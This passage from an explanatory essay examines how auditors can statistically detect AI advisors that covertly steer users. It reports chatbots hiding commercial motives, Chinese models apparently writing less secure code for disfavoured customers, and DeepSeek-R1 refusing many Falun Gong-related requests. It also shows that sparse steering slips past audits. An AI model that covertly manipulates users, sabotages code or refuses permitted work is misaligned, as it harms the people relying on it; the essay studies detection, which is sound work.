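People noticed less often here than in the experiment by Werner and colleagues, perhaps because a favourite is easier to spot when there are only two products. Other studies suggest that many people miss commercial steering. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports that in a study of 179 people by Tang and colleagues, users often failed to recognise advertisements in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed advertising. In Sabour and colleagues' financial problems, 13.2% of people who talked to the manipulative agent that had no special tactics mentioned an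 ulterior motive. Nobody had asked them about one, so more may have suspected it.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience with an AI advisor makes people more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants discussed five reasoning questions with an advisor. On the first four, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded how often the participant gave in.

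When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the advisor that had always been wrong persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question, compared with 95% for the one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%. Participants felt unsure about the questions in those two experiments. Jones and colleagues then used questions that participants had answered correctly and confidently. With feedback, the always-wrong advisor persuaded 21% of them and the always-right advisor 67%. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

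People learned from feedback that an advisor was unreliable, but not why. After the first experiment, participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the advisor's false statements were mistakes, and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. Those with the always-wrong advisor gave average ratings of 5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for instructions to mislead. Telling the two apart was as hard for people who had talked to the advisor as it is for auditors. Clients of a shading advisor would have even less evidence, because it is wrong only slightly more often than an honest one.

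### Which shifts an audit could see

The table compares these effects with the two-point fall in accuracy from the supplier example. The last column uses the earlier sample-size formula, with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power. For the shopping assistant and the political conversations, the calculation assumes people would otherwise split about evenly between the two options.

| Advisor | Shift in percentage points | Share who noticed | Decisions needed in each group |
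|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant (Werner and colleagues) | 36 | 61% | 26 |
| Chatbot that openly promotes books (Salvi and colleagues) | 34 | 22% | 29 |
| Financial agent with a hidden motive (Sabour and colleagues) | 33 | 13% (unprompted) | 32 |
| One openly persuasive political conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 21 | – | 80 |
| Chatbot that covertly promotes books (Salvi and colleagues) | 14 | 15% | 180 |
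| Supplier advisor whose accuracy falls from 90% to 88% | 2 | – | 3,840 |
| Eight weeks of covert political argument (Velez and colleagues) | 1 | – | 39,000 |

A company that awards 1,000 contracts a year, with the advisor's favoured supplier bidding on half of them, could detect a 14-point shift in less than five months. It would need nearly eight years to detect the two-point fall in accuracy and about 78 years to detect a one-point shift in choices. An online shop with 100,000 purchases a month could detect any of these effects within a month if it had a suitable comparison group.

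The shifts in the commercial experiments are large partly because the advisors tried to steer people at every opportunity. If the covert book chatbot steered people in only one conversation in ten, the 14-point shift would shrink to 1.4 points, and an auditor would need about 16,000 choices in each group to detect it. A large shop could collect that many, but most companies choosing suppliers could not.

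The number of contracts an auditor needs also depends heavily on what the auditor counts. Suppose the favoured supplier wins 50% of contracts when the advisor has no stake and 64% when it has one. An auditor who counts wins needs about 190 contracts in each group to detect the change. Suppose also that the contracts the advisor diverts to the supplier fail 30% of the time, compared with 10% if they had gone to the rival. The overall failure rate then rises from 10% to 12.8%, so an auditor who counts failures needs about 2,000 contracts in each group.

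Counting how often a supplier wins is quicker, but the supplier may deserve to win more often on the contracts where the advisor has a stake. Salvi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the sponsored books at random. A company cannot randomly assign quality to its suppliers, but it can vary the advisor's instructions while keeping the products the same.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, researchers added short user requests to conversations in which a model had been promoting a sponsored product. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The products were the same with and without the request, so their quality cannot explain the change. The same comparison would be less useful against an advisor with a motive of its own, which might keep favouring a supplier whatever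 the user asked.

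## Outcome tests of released AI models

An auditor can create an incentive comparison for an AI model at any time by repeating a question with one irrelevant detail changed, such as the customer's name, whereas an auditor who suspects a sumo wrestler has to wait until the wrestler needs an eighth win.

Several companies have used this method to test whether Chinese models write less secure software for customers the Chinese government dislikes. Security flaws resemble shaded advice because a program can work perfectly and still let a hacker in, and because honest programmers often leave such flaws by mistake.

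### Software for a control system in Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes the company's test of DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. Each prompt began with a line telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Some versions of this line also named a type of customer, a place or group, or both, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers tried 121 versions with every task and ran each combination five times, which gave 30,250 answers.

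An AI judge scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person also scored, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. With nothing added to the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

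Each wording has 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 of them, compared with 47 or 48 for the plain prompt. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03). That would be fair evidence if CrowdStrike had chosen the Tibetan control system in advance, but it had 120 wordings to compare with the plain prompt. About six of those would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, about three of them in the direction of worse code. After the simple correction for 120 comparisons, a wording would need to reach about 33% to count as significant.

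CrowdStrike says that several wordings made a statistically significant difference, and that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong led to less secure code. Its report gives no p-values and does not mention a correction for multiple comparisons. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter published by Lawfare, suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking. He pointed out that the 27% comes from one very specific scenario and that readers can only guess at the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet.

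A request for an industrial control system that doesn't mention Tibet is a closer comparison than the plain prompt. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a Washington Post report on earlier CrowdStrike results, in which 22.8% of answers to such a request had flaws. That is exactly 57 answers out of 250. If this figure and the Tibet figure both rest on 250 answers, the p-value for the effect of adding Tibet is about 0.26. Nearly half of the original gap would then come from the words "industrial control system", which have nothing to do with Chinese politics.

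In the same report, 42.1% of DeepSeek-R1's responses were unsafe when the control system was for the Islamic State. The model refused 61% of requests for that group, which left perhaps 97 answers. With 97 answers, the p-value for the difference from 22.8% would be about 0.0004, roughly the level needed for significance after the correction. But a developer in any country might train its model not to help the Islamic State. The refusals also make the comparison unreliable, because the tasks the model agreed to do may have been harder to make secure than the ones it refused.

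The 250 answers for each wording come from only 50 tasks, with five answers per task. If answers to the same task have a correlation of 0.5, each set of 250 gives about as much information as 83 independent answers. Treating the Tibetan and plain prompts as separate groups of that size gives a p-value of about 0.21. However, both prompts used the same tasks, so a paired comparison could bring the p-value below 0.03 again. The report does not include the task-by-task results needed for that comparison.

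CrowdStrike could have run a stronger test on its existing data by pooling answers across wordings. Ten wordings that mention Tibet would give 2,500 answers. If those answers were independent, the test would detect a rise of about three percentage points 80% of the time.

### What else could explain the gap

If the gap is real, it may be unintended. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the gap, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. The company suggests emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject has bad effects on others. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training the model to comply might have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which might make its code worse when those names appear.

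Slashdot lists three other explanations. DeepSeek-R1 may be sabotaging the work on government instructions, or it may infer for itself that a rebellious region should get flawed code. Either would be shading. The third explanation is that the code it learned from may be worse for some regions, for example because fewer experienced programmers work there, which would produce honest error. Emergent misalignment is hard to classify, because it doesn't require the model to aim at a bad result.

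A Slashdot commenter suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the model may waste its reasoning on working out why the customer matters. He suspects that mentioning the Monty Python film crew would have the same effect.

CrowdStrike's prompt wordings cannot show whether the flaws come from politics, thin training data or distraction. The places and groups on its list are the United States, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet, the South China Sea disputes, Uyghurs, Falun Gong and the Islamic State. None is both obscure and uncontroversial, as Bhutan would be. If code for a control system in Bhutan had as many flaws as code for one in Tibet, either of the other two explanations would be better than politics.

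DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes refused after writing a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning. These open refusals do not show that the model deliberately wrote poor code when it did comply.

The public discussion was less careful about intent. Uren quotes a Republican congressman who said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" to undermine American security. Uren thought the technical evidence did not entirely justify this claim.

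### A replication that was too small

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz and a colleague, Aditya Singh, tried to repeat CrowdStrike's result. They tested two of its prominent triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs of each, and saw no noticeable difference in how vulnerable the code was. They still saw none when they switched to an AI judge that answered a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw.

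With 100 answers per wording, their test had only about a 28% chance of detecting the rise CrowdStrike reported, from 19% to 27.2%. It would have needed about 410 answers per wording for an 80% chance. If "no noticeable difference" means no statistically significant difference, that result is only about 1.3 times as likely if there is no gap as it is if there is a gap of that size.

They also ran the triggers on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests that Meta and CrowdStrike developed. It checks code with fixed rules rather than an AI judge. Again they saw no difference, in a test that would have had about a 64% chance of detecting the same gap. If the two null results are treated as independent, together they are about 3.5 times as probable if there is no gap as they are if the gap exists. They should make a reader somewhat more doubtful of CrowdStrike's finding, but they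 do not refute it.

The two studies may not have measured the same thing. In the replication, the AI judge rated about 85% of the answers to the plain prompt as vulnerable, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's study. A reader who looked through the replication's answers agreed that they were insecure. CrowdStrike had not published its tasks or the details of its judge, so the replicators wrote their own. They acknowledge that they had no background in security.

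A baseline flaw rate of 85% leaves little room for a trigger to raise it. If a trigger increased the odds of a flaw by as much as CrowdStrike reported, the rate would rise from 85% to about 90%, and a test with 100 answers per wording would detect that increase less than one time in five.

The researchers also tested for a general loss of ability. DeepSeek-R1 solved ordinary programming problems normally even when the prompt was full of hostility toward the Chinese government. It began to refuse only when they described the customer as affiliated with "a Falun Gong terrorist group".

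Anyone who repeats the study should plan for a gap smaller than 8.2 points, because the most extreme of many results is usually partly due to luck and tends to shrink when measured again. A replication would need about 1,500 answers per wording to detect the 4.4-point difference between control systems in general and those in Tibet.

### Tests of newer models

Others have since run similar tests on DeepSeek-R1's successors and rivals. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes a test of four Chinese models and one American model in May 2026. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the customer was part of the US government. The vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, and by 20% and 5% for the other two. It fell by 18% for the American model, Claude Opus 4.6.

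Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests, but because of refusals it could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, according to its technical appendix. If those were spread evenly over the five models and 27 wordings, each combination would have seven or eight programs. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, but even with 15 programs, a rise of 5% or 20% could easily be luck. The 130% rise is less likely to be luck, though with so few programs, one or two very bad ones can change the average a lot.

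Some prompts also differed in more than the customer. One described an American defence contractor whose code had to meet named security standards, while the neutral prompt gave no guidance on security, so an honest model should write different code for the two. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, but recommends banning the Chinese models it tested from US government work and critical infrastructure.

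Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, reports a cleaner experiment by the company Hirundo. Hirundo repeatedly asked a version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service for storing users' secrets, changing only the phrase that named the customer. It then attacked each finished program with ready-made exploits, so the count of flaws did not depend on an AI judge's opinion. Programs for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than programs for a Chinese one.

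Hirundo built 190 programs for each of these customers. The strength of the evidence depends on how many programs were hackable to begin with. A 19% relative increase would have a p-value of about 0.14 if the rate rose from 40% to 47.6%, but about 0.02 if it rose from 60% to 71.4%. The experiment also used only one kind of program, so it provides little evidence about the model's other work.

Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and reports that the gap disappeared. Removing a suspected cause and seeing the effect disappear is better evidence about the cause than any comparison of customers. The result would suggest that political training caused the gap, but not that anyone planned for the model to produce insecure code. However, Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, and the alteration may have changed the model in other ways.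 Hirundo has released the altered model, so an independent group could repeat the experiment.

### Details that change an honest model's answers

All these tests assume that an irrelevant detail would make no difference to an honest model. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, 2026) studied details that give nobody an obvious motive for deliberate underperformance. They gave two models 1,055 programming problems, either with a neutral prompt or with one of 18 descriptions of the developer asking for help. The descriptions combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders and two levels of experience.

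Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt and slightly fewer with each description. The declines ranged from 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points, and only one was significant after correction for 18 comparisons. When the prompt described an Indian, non-binary junior developer, the model failed 78 problems it had solved with the neutral prompt and solved 40 it had failed.

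The score fell in all 18 comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because every comparison uses the same single run of the neutral prompt. If that run was lucky, all the descriptions would look harmful. The average fall of 1.5 points is about two standard errors, judging by how often two runs disagreed.

By contrast, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate with each of the 18 descriptions than with the neutral prompt, by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points, and every increase was significant. But the model often ran out of space before finishing an answer, on 275 problems with the neutral prompt and on an average of about 203 with a description. The published percentages are shares of all 1,055 problems, so unfinished answers evidently counted as failures. Most of the apparent benefit came from finishing more often, since accuracy among finished answers was about 49.6% with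 the neutral prompt and 51.0% with a description.

Neither model's security flaws varied systematically with the description, but the problems gave little opportunity for such flaws. An automated scanner raised only 40 warnings, all of low severity, in about 20,000 of Gemini's programs.

An auditor should therefore compare the effect of an irrelevant detail with the spread of results over many harmless details, rather than treat every reliable effect as a sign of bad faith. Suppose CrowdStrike had also tried 50 uncontroversial places, and the share of flawed answers averaged 20% with a standard deviation of four points. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The model's harmless sensitivity to names would account for a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, because the squares of these two standard deviations add up to the square of the total. About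 two of the 50 places would then have a share of flawed answers at least as high as Tibet's 27.2%.

### Three faults that looked like a policy

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Some suspected the company of lowering quality on purpose to cope with demand. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) denied this and blamed three faults in the systems that run the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, one put odd characters or broken code into answers, and one made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

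Anthropic's denial that it had lowered quality deliberately was weak evidence, because a company that had done so might have said the same. The faults were much better evidence, because they had particular start and end dates and affected particular models. They also put stray characters in some answers, which a plan to save computing power would not explain. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's dates for two of the faults. One affected a small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and became worse on August 29. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5.

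Anthropic then corrected the faults and said on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it saw no ongoing problems. Its explanation is convincing, but outsiders could not independently confirm what it found in its own systems.

Outcome statistics were rather poor at revealing the infrastructure faults that reduced Claude's performance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the drop at first looked like normal variation, and The Decoder reports that the faults went unnoticed inside the company for too long. In the worst hour, on August 31, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. If accuracy on those requests had fallen from 90% to 80%, overall accuracy would have fallen by 1.6 points. To have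 an 80% chance of detecting this drop, an outside auditor would have needed about 5,900 questions before the fault and another 5,900 within that hour.

Users could have tested their suspicion by asking the same questions at busy and quiet times. But the effects of a routing fault can also vary with traffic, so even a clear difference would not have proved that anyone intended it.

### Other models as a benchmark

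Honest models differ widely, which is a problem for an auditor who cannot inspect a developer's systems and instead checks whether a model makes more mistakes than its competitors. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Its November 2026 report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. An October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

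Suppose two models each know the answers to half the questions, but one guesses at Astra's rate and the other at Argon's. The first answers 29.5% of all questions wrong and the second 2%. This difference could come entirely from how readily each model admits that it does not know. But an auditor who used the second model as the honest benchmark would find an excess of more than 27 percentage points in the first, far more than a shading advisor could risk.

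Other models are more useful for measuring how a change of wording affects difficulty. If several unrelated models also write worse code for a control system in Tibet, DeepSeek's political training is a poor explanation for its worse code. CrowdStrike gave its prompts to Western models too, and Uren notes that one of them had a 16% rate of flaws with the plain prompt, close to DeepSeek-R1's 19%. CrowdStrike does not report how that model's rate changed when the prompt mentioned Tibet. Comparing the changes in two models takes twice as many answers per wording from each model as measuring the change in one, because chance affects both changes.

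### Airline screens that favoured their owners

Airlines steered customers with software long before AI models existed. In the early 1980s, US travel agents booked most flights through computer systems that belonged to airlines. American Airlines owned Sabre, the largest, and United Airlines owned Apollo. These systems listed their owners' flights ahead of competitors'.

In 1981 American Airlines found that travel agents using its Sabre display chose the flight on the first line more than half the time, and a flight on the first screen 92% of the time. These figures did not prove that the order influenced agents, since a fair list would also put the most suitable flight first. Bookings for the same flight before and after it moved were better evidence. After New York Air began to compete with American between New York and Detroit, its flights dropped to the bottom of the display. Its bookings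 there fell to almost nothing, and it abandoned the route. If a flight's share of bookings falls from 50% to 8%, about 15 bookings before the move and 15 after it are enough to detect the change.

Robert Crandall, American Airlines' president, provided the evidence of intent when he told Congress that preferential display, and the extra market share it brought, was the competitive reason for creating the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, banned biased displays. It could do so because the systems ranked flights by explicit rules, whereas an AI model's recommendations don't follow a list of rules that a regulator could read.

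After the ban, agencies that used an airline's system still gave that airline more than its share of bookings, which people in the industry called the halo effect. The airline's sales staff also visited those agencies and offered them bonuses, so no one could tell from the bookings alone whether the software was still biased. Showing the same agents flights in random order would have separated the effect of the screen from the effect of the bonuses.
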